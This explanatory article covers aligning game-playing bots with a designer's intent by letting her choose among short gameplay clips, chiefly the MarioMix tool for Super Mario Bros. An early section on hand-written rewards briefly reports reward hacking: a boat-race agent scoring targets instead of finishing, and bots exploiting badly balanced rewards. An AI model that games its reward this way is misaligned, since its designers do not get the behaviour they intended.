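# Comparing short gameplay clips to align bot behaviour with what people want

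## The problem of telling a game bot how to behave

A game bot is a program that plays a video game in place of a person. Studios use bots as opponents and teammates for human players, and as testers. *Winning Isn't Everything* (2019) notes that designers usually rely on human playtesters to learn whether a game runs without faults and gives the experience they intended. A trained bot can take over part of that work, but its usefulness depends on how it plays. For example, a bot that finishes every level by the fastest route reveals little about what a timid player will run into.

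Suppose a designer is working on a platform game like *Super Mario Bros.*, in which the character runs and jumps from left to right past enemies, gaps and coins. The first part of her level is full of enemies, and she wants a test bot that avoids them, as a nervous beginner would. The last part is an open run to the finish, where she wants the bot to rush because she suspects that fast players will overshoot a platform. She could explain this to a colleague in two sentences, but she cannot program a learning system. In *MarioMix*, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021) proposed showing designers like her short clips of existing bots and letting them pick the one that fits. Whether this serves her better than the alternatives depends on what she would have to do to use them.

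### Policies, playstyles and rewards

A policy is the rule by which a bot chooses an action in each situation. For example, a policy might have the bot jump when an enemy is two steps ahead with solid ground beyond it, and run and then jump when there is a gap ahead. A playstyle is the recognisable manner in which a policy plays, such as cautious, fast or coin-collecting. Researchers use the word loosely, and *Winning Isn't Everything* describes its own notion of style as vague. For platform games, Cilan and Özgövde (2025), in *UBCL*, suggest traits that a program can measure: whether the player explores or races, how much the player avoids enemies, and what share of the collectibles the player picks up. Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026), in *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, compare a style to an adverb, because it modifies how the bot does a task, such as finishing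 the level, without changing the task. A playstyle shows only over a series of actions, because no single jump is cautious or reckless.

Most research on bots with distinct playstyles uses reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent tries an action, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour over many attempts to score higher. The reward function is the rule that produces the number, and the designer has to express everything they want from the bot through it. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, write it as R(s, a), the immediate reward for taking action a in state s. The agent looks for the policy, or way of choosing actions, with the highest expected total R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where the subscripts count time steps and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets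 how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones.

### Why a hand-written reward misses the intent

For the rushing part of the level, an engineer might give the bot one point for every step to the right, and for the cautious part, add a penalty for coming near an enemy. Microsoft Research's *Designer-centered reinforcement learning* describes a similar attempt in a simpler setting, where a dot has to steer around two walls to reach a goal. Rewarded only for speed, the agent scraped along the walls. When the penalty for being close to the walls was too heavy, it swung much too wide. In one badly balanced version, it moved to the point farthest from any wall and never went to the goal. The researchers wanted it to move like a human player, and had used distance from the wall as a stand-in for that. They concluded that a desired style is much easier to recognise than to describe mathematically,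 which is also the premise behind choosing between clips. They based this conclusion on experience and listed a user study as future work.

This failure, in which an agent collects the reward without doing what its designer meant, is called reward hacking. In a well-known case, retold in Arzate Cruz and Igarashi's survey, an agent in a boat race earned more by hitting targets along the track than by heading for the finish. Even a reward that works in testing can fail later. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) points out that designers write rewards with particular situations in mind, and that the same reward can produce unwanted behaviour in a situation nobody considered. A penalty for touching enemies might make a bot sensibly cautious where enemies walk slowly, but keep it from ever leaving the starting point where they are fast.

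In practice, people adjust the reward and train again. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that all eight self-driving car teams that described how they arrived at their rewards had adjusted them by trial and error until the result looked satisfactory. This is weak evidence about games, but game development has a further obstacle, which is that the person who decides how a character should behave is often not the person who can edit the code. Jacob, Devlin and Hofmann (2020), in *It's Unwieldy and It Takes a Lot of Time*, interviewed 17 people who build game agents, and seven of them stressed the importance of designers' control over the result. One designer, whose studio did not use machine learning, had to ask an engineer for almost any change in how a character behaved.

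Recent systems have removed some of this difficulty. Capobianco and colleagues trained a single policy for the action game *Horizon Forbidden West* on a sum of rewards:

total reward = task reward + θ₁ × style reward 1 + θ₂ × style reward 2 + …

The 18 weights θ are inputs to the policy, so a user can change them while the bot is playing. When the researchers switched the requested weapon, the bot took 3.5 decisions on average to comply, at five decisions a second. A designer with such a bot for her platform game could raise the "avoid enemies" weight at the start of the level and lower it near the end. But somebody still has to write the reward for each style, and a reward can still produce behaviour its writer didn't intend. The researchers rewarded the bot for removing parts from enemy machines, and counted a part as removed whether the bot had detached it or destroyed it. The bot came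 to rely on explosives, which the paper calls a crude strategy.

The weights are also hard to set. As the weight on close combat rose, the share of fights the bot won could fall from nearly all to 40%, and the user has to decide how large a drop to accept. Cilan and Özgövde add that nothing links a set of reward weights to the way a known human player plays. The designer has to watch the bot to see what behaviour the weights produce.

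### Six ways to instruct a bot

Writing a reward is one way to tell an agent how to behave, but it requires programming skill and the foresight to anticipate every way the agent could exploit the reward. In the platform game, the reward might subtract ten points for each enemy touched in the first part and add one point for each step to the right in the last part. Other methods make different demands on the person. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) sorts deliberate feedback by what the person is trying to do: evaluate what the agent did, instruct it in what to do, or describe something about the task.

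The simplest form of evaluation is to mark single actions good or bad, which researchers call critique. For example, a designer presses a minus button when Mario jumps over an enemy he could have waited out. This takes almost no skill, but she has to pay constant attention, and her timing matters. By the time she presses the button, Mario has landed and done something else, so the system has to work out which action she meant. A mark may also refer to one moment or to a whole sequence, as Arzate Cruz and Igarashi note in their survey. This ambiguity is a serious problem for playstyles, because she may dislike Mario's general haste rather than any particular jump.

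She can also give the bot advice instead of a verdict, such as telling it to stand still until the enemy turns round. Action advice gives the system more information than a minus, because it identifies the better action as well as rejecting the worse one. But she has to know what the better action is. According to the survey, this kind of instruction assumes that the person has a near-optimal policy in mind, at least for that moment.

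The designer can also demonstrate the behaviour by playing the first part of the level cautiously herself. This conveys her whole manner of playing, including habits she could not have put into words. It takes no programming, but it does take skill at the game. If she falls into the second gap, the recording includes the fall, and a learning system that treats demonstrations as examples of good play has no way to detect that it was a mistake. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, explicitly make the usual assumption that a demonstration is optimal by the person's own standards. A designer who wants a bot that plays better than she does, or one that makes a beginner's mistakes convincingly, will struggle to record such a demonstration.

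A designer can also describe what she wants in words, such as "keep away from the turtles until the pipe, then run." For a long time, bots could do little with a sentence like that. *Reward Design with Language Models* (2023) used a language model to supply the reward, so that people could state their objectives more easily. *PlayCraft* (2026) describes agents built on models such as GPT-6 that begin playing an unfamiliar game from a brief instruction, seeing the same screen and using the same controls as a human player. For a designer who cannot program, words are now the strongest alternative to comparing clips, because she only has to write a sentence. But that sentence can leave the degree unclear. "Keep away" might mean a wide detour or a narrow miss, and she will know which one she got, and perhaps which one she wanted, only after watching the bot play.

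The remaining way is for the designer to choose between behaviours. The system shows her two clips of the first part of the level. Mario waits for each enemy to pass in one and stamps on them in the other, and she picks the first. This is called a pairwise comparison. She needs no code, no skill with the controller and no vocabulary for playstyles, but she does have to watch and remember both clips and prefer one of them. Her answer carries little information, because it doesn't include her reasons and can't indicate a behaviour that neither clip contains. A system can use the answer to select a finished policy, as MarioMix does, or to train a reward model, which is a reward function learned from people's choices.

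Many researchers prefer comparisons because they think people find it easier to say which of two things is better than to score each one. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues describe this as an assumption in the field.

### The interaction cycle and what it costs

All six ways involve repetition, because hardly anybody gets the bot they want from the first instruction. An interaction cycle is one round of showing behaviour, receiving the person's answer and showing the result. If the person spends w seconds watching, d seconds deciding and c seconds waiting for the computer to produce the next behaviour, a session of n cycles lasts about n × (w + d + c) seconds.

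A person who writes rewards spends most of the time waiting. Microsoft's researchers report that a single training run takes hours. A designer interviewed by Jacob and colleagues had to wait days for each new version of an agent, which limited how many ideas the designer could try. An engineer in the same study recalled learning that a first experiment would need a couple of weeks to teach the agent anything. Critique has short cycles, but Arzate Cruz and Igarashi warn that interactive methods may need up to millions of them in complex games. At ten seconds each, one million cycles would take a person nearly 2,800 hours.

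The formula measures time but not effort. User fatigue is the tiredness that makes people give less or worse feedback as a session goes on, and the survey names it as something designers of interactive systems must plan for. Waiting is dull, but it leaves the person free to rest or do other work, whereas watching and deciding require attention. A tool that removes the waiting therefore shortens the cycle, but it may not make the session less tiring, since the person makes more decisions per minute. MarioMix links the two, calling fast cycles essential for avoiding fatigue. That link is plausible where the tool also needs few cycles.

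### What "top-down" means

Arzate Cruz and Igarashi call their approach in MarioMix a top-down method but never formally define the term. They come closest in their conclusions, where they say the method "consists of evaluating short gameplay clips". Their text best supports the interpretation that the person judges whole stretches of finished play and the system works out which button the bot presses and when. They contrast their method with critique and action advice, which both work on single actions, and describe their own as higher-level because the user assigns entire policies to parts of the game.

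Metz, Lindner and colleagues classify feedback by the span of behaviour it addresses, from a single state through a segment and a full episode to the agent's behaviour as a whole. Critique of a jump is at the fine end of this scale, while top-down feedback addresses longer spans, where playstyles become visible. The designer in the example says "this one" about several seconds of careful play without discussing any individual jump. If she later cares about one particular jump, she has no direct way to ask for it through top-down feedback.

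On this reading, top-down feedback alone cannot explain why MarioMix should be quick. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi compare it with an earlier tool for *Super Mario Bros.* that used interactive evolution, a search in which a person picks which candidates to breed for the next generation. They acknowledge that users of that tool also judged clips of bots. Their second reason for MarioMix's short cycles is that it computes all its policies in advance, so c is close to zero. Watching clips and computing policies in advance are separate design choices, so evidence that one helps is not necessarily evidence that the other does.

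The case for the method is that choosing among clips of ready-made bots makes interaction cycles shorter than other ways of instructing a bot do, and spares users fatigue. These benefits matter only if the finished bot plays as the user intended, because a user who picked clips at random would also have very short cycles and would hardly get tired.

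## How MarioMix turns clip choices into a bot

MarioMix builds bots for *Super Mario Bros.* Arzate Cruz and Igarashi made it as a proof of concept for a general framework in which an expert computes a set of policies for a game, and a designer who knows no machine learning chooses among them by watching clips. They first presented it in the extended abstracts of CHI PLAY 2020, a symposium on how people interact with games. The version dated 2021 has the same abstract.

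The policies are finished before the designer opens the tool, so what she can get from it depends heavily on the expert's earlier choices about which game features the policies respond to and which rewards they maximise.

### What the policies respond to

Before computing a policy, someone has to define the possible situations, called states. In MarioMix, a state consists of a 3×3 grid of the terrain near Mario, the positions of the two nearest enemies, and a flag for whether there is a cliff. The enemy positions are coarse, with only seven possible values. For each state, a policy selects one of ten actions.

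This sparse description keeps the computation manageable, because the solver, the program that computes the policies, has to find an action for every state. Even if the grid recorded each cell only as solid or empty, its nine cells would allow 2⁹ = 512 arrangements, and each further feature multiplies that number. A third enemy with seven possible positions, for example, would multiply the number of states by seven.

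The drawback is that a policy treats two moments alike whenever their states match. If three turtles walk towards Mario, the policy ignores the farthest one. It also has no information about how far along the level Mario is. The designer from the earlier example wants her bot to be careful at the start of the level and hasty at the end, but a single policy will react the same way to an enemy on flat ground in both places. MarioMix can give her this change only by switching policies partway through.

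### One model of the game, eleven rewards

The solver comes from earlier work on a fighting game. Arzate Cruz and Ramirez Uresti (2018), in *HRLB⌃2*, designed it to produce bots that look as though a person were playing. Many reinforcement learning methods improve a policy directly by trial and error. HRLB⌃2 first learns a model of the game, which gives the probability T(s′ | s, a) that the game will move to state s′ if the bot takes action a in state s. It then combines the model with a reward function to work out the value V(s) of each state:

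V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The value of a state is the highest total reward the bot can expect from there on, with later rewards discounted by γ. The sum runs over every state s′ that could come next. To find these values, the program uses value iteration, which starts with arbitrary values and applies the formula to all states repeatedly until the values settle. The policy is then to take the action that achieves the maximum in each state. HRLB⌃2 uses SPUDD, a version of value iteration that stores the functions as compact decision diagrams because ordinary tables become too large.

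The transition probabilities do not depend on the reward, so an expert who has a model can swap in a different reward function and solve for a new policy without teaching the bot the game from the beginning. In an invented example that looks only one moment ahead, Mario faces an enemy. According to the model, jumping over it works nine times in ten and otherwise gets him hit, while waiting is always safe. A reward function for a fast player subtracts 1 point for waiting and 5 points for a hit. Jumping then loses 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 points on average and waiting loses 1, so the policy jumps. A reward function for a cautious player raises the penalty for a hit to 50 points. Jumping then loses 5 points on average, so the policy waits.

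Arzate Cruz and Igarashi wrote eleven reward functions by hand for MarioMix, varying how fast the bot moves and how it handles enemies, coins and jumping. Each reward function has its own policy, which gives MarioMix eleven ways of playing.

The fighting-game bot shows how much work such a repertoire can take. For *Street Fighter IV*, Arzate Cruz and Ramirez Uresti wrote a neutral reward R and added a bonus F to bring out each playing style. Part of the bonus depended on the distance to the opponent, rising from 0.01 to 0.15 as the bot approached its preferred distance, which was 6 units in close fighting and 13 in long-range fighting. Someone had to choose all of these numbers. Learning the model took eight hours of observing an expert player and sixteen hours of exploration by the bot. Solving the game for all the styles took about 20 hours, and the researchers had to repeat this step as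 they refined the bot. By their account, solving took nearly 160 of the 170 hours they spent on the bot's hand-made parts.

MarioMix uses a much simpler description of a simpler game, so its policies should take less time to compute. Still, the figures show why Arzate Cruz and Igarashi computed the policies beforehand.

Because the repertoire is computed in advance, an expert does the trial and error of writing rewards once, on behalf of every designer who will use it. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi acknowledge that adapting MarioMix to another game would again require someone who knows machine learning. The designer has some protection against badly written rewards, because she judges what the bot does without seeing the reward behind it. If the "cautious" reward produced a bot that stood at the starting point for the whole level, she would see this in the clip and pick another one, but she could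 not repair the bot herself.

There is some evidence that the solver can produce bots that look human, which matters to a designer who wants a convincing beginner. Arzate Cruz and Ramirez Uresti showed recordings of *Street Fighter IV* matches to people recruited through fighting-game communities and asked which character was more likely to be controlled by a human. They collected 171 completed surveys, each covering three matches. Respondents judged the HRLB⌃2 bot to be human more often than the human beginner and intermediate player, and much more often than the game's built-in bots. Only the advanced human player scored higher, but the bot had learned from that player. The result is weak evidence about whether policies made from eleven different rewards in a platform game would each look like a kind of person.

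The fighting-game bot also switched styles by itself during a fight, based on its updated estimate of how well each one was working. In MarioMix, the user chooses the style, once for each part of the level.

### A session with the tool

The designer first chooses whether to divide the level into 3, 5 or 10 segments. With more segments, she can change the playstyle more often, but she has more choices to make and the clips are shorter.

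The paper is confusing about how short. It gives clip lengths of 2.5, 5.2 and 8.7 seconds "from low to high", which would seem to pair the shortest clips with the fewest segments. That makes no sense if each clip shows one segment of the same level. Multiplying the numbers in the opposite order suggests what Arzate Cruz and Igarashi meant:

| Segments | Likely clip length | Total for the level |
|---|---|---|
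| 3 | 8.7 s | 26.1 s |
| 5 | 5.2 s | 26.0 s |
| 10 | 2.5 s | 25.0 s |

The totals nearly agree, so the level probably takes about 26 seconds to play, and the paper probably lists the clip lengths in reverse.

Suppose she chooses five segments, with most of the enemies in the first two and the open run in the last two. For the first segment, MarioMix picks two policies at random from the repertoire and shows her a clip of each. She can watch them together or one after the other. In one clip, Mario runs straight at the first turtle. In the other, he waits for it to pass, then goes back for a coin. The second is close to what she wants, but her nervous beginner would not turn back towards an enemy for a coin.

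She can now press "more" to see a policy similar to the one she is watching. She doesn't have to explain what she liked, but she also can't tell the tool to keep the waiting and drop the coin-collecting. MarioMix returns whatever policy its similarity measure ranks as close, and that policy might share the coin-collecting rather than the waiting.

She can instead play the segment herself. MarioMix compares her run with the repertoire and shows her the two nearest policies. It uses her run only as a search query, so the bot will not copy her mistakes. At worst, a mistake changes the measurements enough to bring up the wrong candidates. She therefore needs less skill than she would to train a bot by demonstration, but she still has to play well enough for her style to show.

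When a clip satisfies her, she assigns its policy to the segment and moves on to the next. MarioMix can automatically fill any segments she leaves undecided, but Arzate Cruz and Igarashi's explanation of the rule it uses is too garbled to follow with confidence. The details would matter if, for example, she had assigned a cautious policy to the first two segments and a fast one to the last two. Copying a neighbouring segment would make the middle one cautious or fast, but finding a policy that resembles all her choices might produce something in between, which she never asked for.

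Finally, she watches the assembled bot play the whole level. This check matters because the same policy can behave differently depending on the situation it starts from. A clip shows how a policy handles a segment from one starting position. In the full level, Mario enters the segment at whatever speed and height the previous policy left him with, and the enemies may have moved. A policy that looked calm in its clip might have to start with an emergency jump.

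With eleven policies, a random pair has a 2 in 11 chance, or about 18%, of including the one that suits her best. But if each policy takes about 26 seconds to play the level, she could watch all of them in every segment in 11 × 26 = 286 seconds, which is less than five minutes. The total is roughly the same for 3, 5 or 10 segments, since the footage is the same however it is cut. She could therefore skip the search functions and watch everything, although she would have trouble remembering it all. With 300 policies, watching everything would take more than two hours, so she would depend on the search functions and the similarity measure behind them.

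### Measuring how alike two policies are

To compare two policies, or ways of playing, MarioMix counts how often each action occurs and how often the bot visits each state. It then calculates the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between the two sets of frequencies. A small error means the policies are similar. Squaring prevents positive and negative differences from cancelling out and gives large differences more weight.

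This example uses invented numbers, with three actions and three situations instead of MarioMix's ten actions and much larger set of states. The designer plays a segment, running 50% of the time, jumping 20% and waiting 30%. The tool has to find the two of three policies that are closest to this play.

| | Run | Jump | Wait | Path clear | Enemy near | Gap ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's run | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
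| Cautious policy | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Fast policy | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Jumping policy | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

For the cautious policy, the differences in actions are 0.1, 0 and −0.1. Their squares add up to 0.02, and dividing by three gives an error of about 0.007. The differences in situations are 0.1, −0.1 and 0, which gives the same error. If the tool adds the two errors, the cautious policy is about 0.013 away from the designer's run. The same calculation gives 0.067 for the fast policy and 0.107 for the jumping policy.

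MarioMix would therefore show her the cautious policy and the fast one. The cautious policy is a good match. The fast policy never waits, and its error is five times as large, but it ranks second because the jumping policy is even further away. The search always returns the two nearest policies, even when nothing in the repertoire resembles what the designer did.

How the two errors are combined can greatly affect which policies count as similar. The squared differences between two sets of frequencies add up to at most 2, so the average error can reach 0.2 over ten actions but only about 0.004 over 512 states. If a tool added these averages without adjusting for the number of entries, similarity would depend almost entirely on the actions rather than on where Mario spent his time. Giving the states more weight would avoid this, as would leaving out the states that neither run visited.

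A deeper limitation comes from counting itself. Consider two invented runs of six steps each, in which Mario has an enemy near him for the first two steps and a clear path for the other four:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situation in both runs | Enemy near | Enemy near | Path clear | Path clear | Path clear | Path clear |
| First run | Wait | Wait | Run | Jump | Run | Run |
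| Second run | Run | Jump | Wait | Wait | Run | Run |

In the first run, Mario waits for the enemy to pass before he sets off. In the second, he charges at the enemy, jumps over it and then briefly stands still on empty ground. A viewer would call the first run careful and the second reckless. But both contain three steps of running, two of waiting and one of jumping, and both have an enemy nearby for two steps and a clear path for four. Because these counts match, the measure treats the runs as identical, even though the difference between them matters to a designer who wants a bot that avoids enemies.

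The counts lose this difference because they record actions and states separately. Comparing the actions within each state would recover it, since the first run always waits when an enemy is near and the second never does. *An Unsupervised Video Game Playstyle Metric via State Discretization* (Lin, Chiu and Wu, 2021) presents a measure based on this idea. The method learns to sort the game's observations into discrete states without a hand-written list of features, then compares playstyles on observations that fall into the same state. The paper reports high accuracy in identifying playstyles in two racing games and seven Atari games, with both bots and human players. If MarioMix used such a measure, the designer's side of the tool would stay the same, but "more" and the demonstration search would be less likely to offer her a reckless policy in place of a careful one.

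A measure that matches states would still miss some differences in order. One participant in MarioMix's user study wanted Mario to defeat a Koopa Troopa, a turtle-like enemy, and then hit its shell to kill the remaining enemies. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi concede that their similarity measure is too general for such specific events. Matching states would work better only if the states distinguished a shell from a walking turtle, because hitting the shell would then be recorded as an action in a separate state. With states as coarse as MarioMix's, a run with the planned shell attack could look the same as one in which Mario killed the same enemies in other ways.

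The measure's flaws affect which clips the designer sees, but not her final decision, because she can reject any candidate after watching it. A poor measure wastes her time or hides a policy she would have liked, but it cannot put a reckless policy into a segment she assigns herself.

### What a choice changes

Assigning a policy to a segment adds an entry to a list, such as "segment 1: cautious policy". When the finished bot plays, the program checks which segment Mario is in, looks up the assigned policy k and takes the action πₖ(s) that it prescribes for the current state s. The designer chooses k for each segment from policies that the expert had already fixed.

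So her choices don't change the policies, and MarioMix doesn't build a reward model from them, although some other systems that use comparisons do. The paper's title describes the approach as interactive reinforcement learning, but the learning is finished before the interaction starts. A wrong click therefore affects only one segment, and she can correct it by choosing again. In a system that learns from every answer, a careless one could change the bot's behaviour throughout the level.

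For the same reason, MarioMix does not get better at predicting what she wants. Even after she has picked careful policies for two segments full of enemies, the third segment still starts with a random pair. Her list also applies only to the level she made it for. The policies could play another level, because they respond to nearby terrain and enemies, but she would have to choose a policy for each segment again.

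A MarioMix bot follows a sequence of policies, one per segment, without blending them. With eleven policies, there are 11⁵ = 161,051 possible bots for five segments and almost 26 billion for ten. The tool is less flexible than these numbers suggest, because there are still only eleven ways to play any one segment. If none of the eleven policies avoids both enemies and coins in a segment, no combination will do so there. Dividing play into ten short segments would only let a user switch between the same eleven policies more often. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi acknowledge that the small number of policies limits the playstyles users can create.

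*Breeding a Diversity of Super Mario Behaviors* (Sørensen, Olsen and Risi, 2016) describes a *Super Mario Bros.* tool that uses interactive evolution. The user's selections guide the search towards behaviours that did not exist when the session began. A MarioMix user who finds nothing suitable, by contrast, has to accept the closest policy or rely on an expert again to write another reward function and solve the game with it. The expert already has a model of the game, so this is easier than starting over.

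Her choice is also ambiguous. She may assign the cautious policy because it is exactly what she wanted, it was the better of two poor candidates, or she was tired of pressing "more". MarioMix does the same thing in each case, and only she knows how far the bot is from what she wanted.

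## Studies in which people chose among ready-made behaviours

Arzate Cruz and Igarashi tested MarioMix with two professional game developers who had no academic background in machine learning. Both used the tool remotely because of the COVID-19 pandemic. After a short demonstration, the developers built bots intended for automatic playtesting on three *Super Mario Bros.* levels. They then filled in an online survey and gave further comments by phone and e-mail.

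### Two developers and fifteen segments

The survey asked how close the finished bots were to what the developers had envisioned, with the options "not similar at all", "some resemblance", "very similar" and "a perfect match". The two developers answered either "some resemblance" or "very similar", presumably one each. Both said they would like a tool like MarioMix for their own games and that the procedure was effective at producing bots that matched their intentions. The second judgement is generous if one of them saw only some resemblance, but a test bot may not need to match very closely. A designer who wants to know whether timid players get stuck can probably use any bot that is roughly timid.

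The developers worked in much the same way. They spent a couple of minutes trying different numbers of segments and settled on five per level. They found that clips were too short to judge a playstyle with ten segments, and that they could not control what the bot did in particular places with three. They would have preferred to draw the boundaries themselves, so they could give the important parts of a level more segments. In each segment, they looked at the suggested policies first, pressed "more" a few times if they liked neither, and played a demonstration if that failed. They watched clips side by side for a first impression, which made unwanted traits easy to spot, and one at a time when looking for a particular feature.

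Searching by demonstration in MarioMix usually helped, but it could not find the Koopa Troopa shell attack that one developer wanted. A demonstration starts at the beginning of the level and runs until Mario dies or the user closes the window, so a manoeuvre of a second or two hardly changes its overall action and state frequencies. Even a better search could have found the attack only if one of the eleven policies performed it.

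The developers liked the "more" button because it showed them playstyles they had not previously thought suitable for testing. An advantage of showing people behaviour is that they can discover preferences they would not have thought to describe. But their intentions could also change during the session, which complicates the survey result. A developer who gradually comes to want what the tool offers will report a good fit at the end, even if the bot is far from her original idea. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi could have checked for this by asking the developers to write down what they wanted before they saw any clips.

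The participating developers spent between 40 and 60 minutes using MarioMix, or about 2.7 to 4 minutes on each of the 15 segments (three levels of five). Watching all eleven policies in one segment takes just under a minute, at roughly 5.2 seconds a clip, so they spent about three to four times as long on each segment as watching every clip required. Some of that time went into trying out the controls, playing demonstrations and reviewing whole levels, so these averages don't measure how long a single choice took. Still, they suggest that the computer was no longer the main source of delay. Faster computation could hardly have shortened these sessions, but a better search or a clearer display might have.

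The study had no control condition, so it cannot separate the effect of choosing among clips from that of starting with eleven competent bots. The developers might have been just as happy picking from a list of names such as "cautious" and "fast". Arzate Cruz and Igarashi did not time MarioMix against another method or report how many interaction cycles each bot took. They also did not measure fatigue, although the developers described the procedure as entertaining. The study had only two participants. If only three in ten developers wanted such a tool, two chosen at random would both say yes 9% of the time.

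Arzate Cruz and Igarashi call their results preliminary and say they need more tests to confirm that their claims generalise. The study is best read as showing that two professionals could use the tool and got bots they considered useful.

### The same game with interactive evolution

Arzate Cruz and Igarashi claim that MarioMix has shorter interaction cycles than the interactive-evolution tool by Sørensen, Olsen and Risi. They base this claim on how the two tools work.

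*Evolutionary Algorithms for Controllers in Games* (Mautschke, 2019), a student seminar paper, describes the older tool. Each candidate bot is a small neural network that turns Mario's surroundings into button presses. Its inputs are a 3×3 grid around Mario, the angle and distance to the two nearest enemies, whether Mario can jump, and whether he is on the ground. A MarioMix policy responds to similar inputs, though MarioMix records enemy positions more coarsely. The network has one output for each button, and the program presses a button if its output exceeds 0.5. If left and right both exceed 0.5, the program presses only the one with the higher output. With outputs of 0.8 for right, 0.6 for left and 0.7 for jump, Mario would jump to the right.

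A method called NEAT changes these networks over many generations. It starts with very simple networks, combines the connections of parent networks to make offspring, and adds random changes, including new connections. Normally, a formula called a fitness function scores every candidate, and those with higher scores are more likely to breed. Sørensen, Olsen and Risi replaced the formula with a human user. After each generation plays, the user sees nine short animations and picks a favourite, which the program uses to breed the next generation.

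The designer who wants a nervous beginner might see nine incompetent Marios in her first round. One runs into a turtle, another jumps on the spot, and a third happens to stop before an enemy. She picks the third, even though it may have stopped by accident, and hopes that some of its descendants will stop more reliably. In MarioMix, she would instead look for a bot she could use as it is.

*Interactive Super Mario Bros Evolution* (2016), a two-page companion paper on the method, reports that casual users with no programming knowledge guided evolution towards a variety of behaviours. Their bots travelled about as far through the levels as bots evolved with a fitness function. According to Mautschke's summary, the user-guided bots got slightly further, and users tried to get specific behaviours, such as killing every enemy or collecting every coin. The distance result is encouraging because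 it means that people choosing by taste still got bots that could play, but it does not measure whether they got the playstyle they were after. The variety of behaviours is more relevant to that question, but a user can also arrive at an unusual bot without having wanted it.

The two loops differ at almost every step:

| Step | MarioMix | Interactive evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Before the session | An expert writes eleven rewards and computes a policy for each | An expert sets up the networks' inputs and outputs, but no finished bots exist |
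| What the user sees | Two clips of one level segment | Nine animations of the current generation |
| What the user does | Assigns a policy, asks for a similar one, or plays a demonstration | Picks a favourite |
| What the computer does next | Looks up a policy | Breeds new networks and has them play |
| What the next round can contain | The same eleven policies | Behaviour that did not exist before |
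| What the user ends up with | A list of policies for one level | One network that can play any level |

Compared with an evolution tool, MarioMix's design is guaranteed to shorten only the wait, c, in the formula for session length, n × (w + d + c). The wait is shorter because an evolution tool has to create and record new bots after every choice. How much shorter depends on how fast the evolution tool can run the game.

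The watching time w and deciding time d are probably also lower in MarioMix, since a person needs one comparison to choose between two clips and at least eight to find the best of nine. But this difference comes from the number and length of the clips. An evolution tool could show two five-second clips, and MarioMix could show nine policies at once.

The design does not determine the number of cycles, n. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a MarioMix cycle takes 12 seconds and an evolution cycle takes 30. If the designer needs three cycles for each of five segments, her MarioMix session lasts 15 × 12 = 180 seconds. Evolution would take the same time if she were satisfied after six generations, and less if she needed fewer. If she wants the same playstyle on three levels, MarioMix needs 540 seconds, because her list of policies applies to only one level. Evolving a single bot would then be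 slower only if it took more than 18 generations.

These numbers may make evolution look better than it is, because its bots first have to learn to play, while MarioMix starts with bots that already can. This head start is probably MarioMix's main advantage, though its shorter cycles also help.

People may also want more direct control than picking favourites gives them. *Interactive Evolution and Exploration Within Latent Level-Design Space of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) presents a tool for designing game levels, in which a neural network generates each level from a list of numbers. Users could breed the levels they liked or change the numbers themselves. They appreciated both options but slightly preferred changing the numbers. This result is in line with the two developers' wish to draw their own segment boundaries, although it concerns levels, which a person can take in at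 a glance, rather than bots.

### Clips that start where the last one ended

MarioMix users have to review the whole level at the end because each clip shows a policy from only one starting position. Rahtz, Fang and colleagues (2019) avoid this problem in *An Extensible Interactive Interface for Agent Design* by starting each clip from the current moment in the game.

One such interface was tested on *Lunar Lander*, a simple game in which the player must land a spacecraft gently between two flags. The user sees the craft's current position and a video for each available policy, showing where the craft would go if that policy took over for a fixed number of steps. She picks the best video, the craft moves to the end of that clip, and the next set of videos starts there. A *Super Mario Bros.* designer using this interface would see what a cautious policy does when Mario arrives at full speed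 before she commits to it. However, the program has to simulate new clips after every choice, and she has to choose again every few moments.

The user also makes the repertoire herself, so she depends less on an expert. She browses videos of a craft behaving at random and marks frames as showing or not showing a situation she wants, such as the craft being level and nearly still. A neural network learns to recognise the situation from about 400 labelled examples. Reinforcement learning then produces a policy that reaches the situation and stays in it, with the network's output as the reward.

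Rahtz and colleagues first made a policy that stabilised the craft. The craft sometimes drifted to one side, so they marked examples of drifting and used them to make two more policies, one for flying left and one for flying right. A fourth policy switched off the engines for the final drop.

Unlike MarioMix, the interface learns from the user's choices. When she picks one of four videos, the program records that she preferred it to each of the other three. It trains a reward model on these comparisons and uses that model to train a new policy for the whole task. Rahtz and colleagues needed only eight demonstrated landings, which took about 15 minutes, followed by 90 minutes of computer training. The trained policy landed successfully in over 90% of attempts, compared with 80% of demonstrations that reached the landing zone.

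They compared this with two other methods given the same 15 minutes of human time. Learning from comparisons of clips the agent produced during training worked in one of three runs. In the other two, the agent never produced clips that would have let the user express a useful preference, and it learned only to hover. An agent trained to imitate human play learned to bring the craft down, but often crashed it or missed the target.

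The comparison with the hovering agent matters for aligning a bot with clips because people can only prefer what they are shown, so a poor set of clips can make a session useless however carefully they choose. But the comparison is less even than the matching 15 minutes suggest, because it leaves out the roughly one hour it took to define the four policies, and the other methods might have done better with that hour. Rahtz and colleagues also present the work as a case study and report no test with outside users. Their experiment shows that choosing among short futures can teach an agent to do a task. Landing is easier to verify than whether an agent plays the way someone had in mind, because a landing either succeeds or fails.

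### Repairing a bot instead of choosing one

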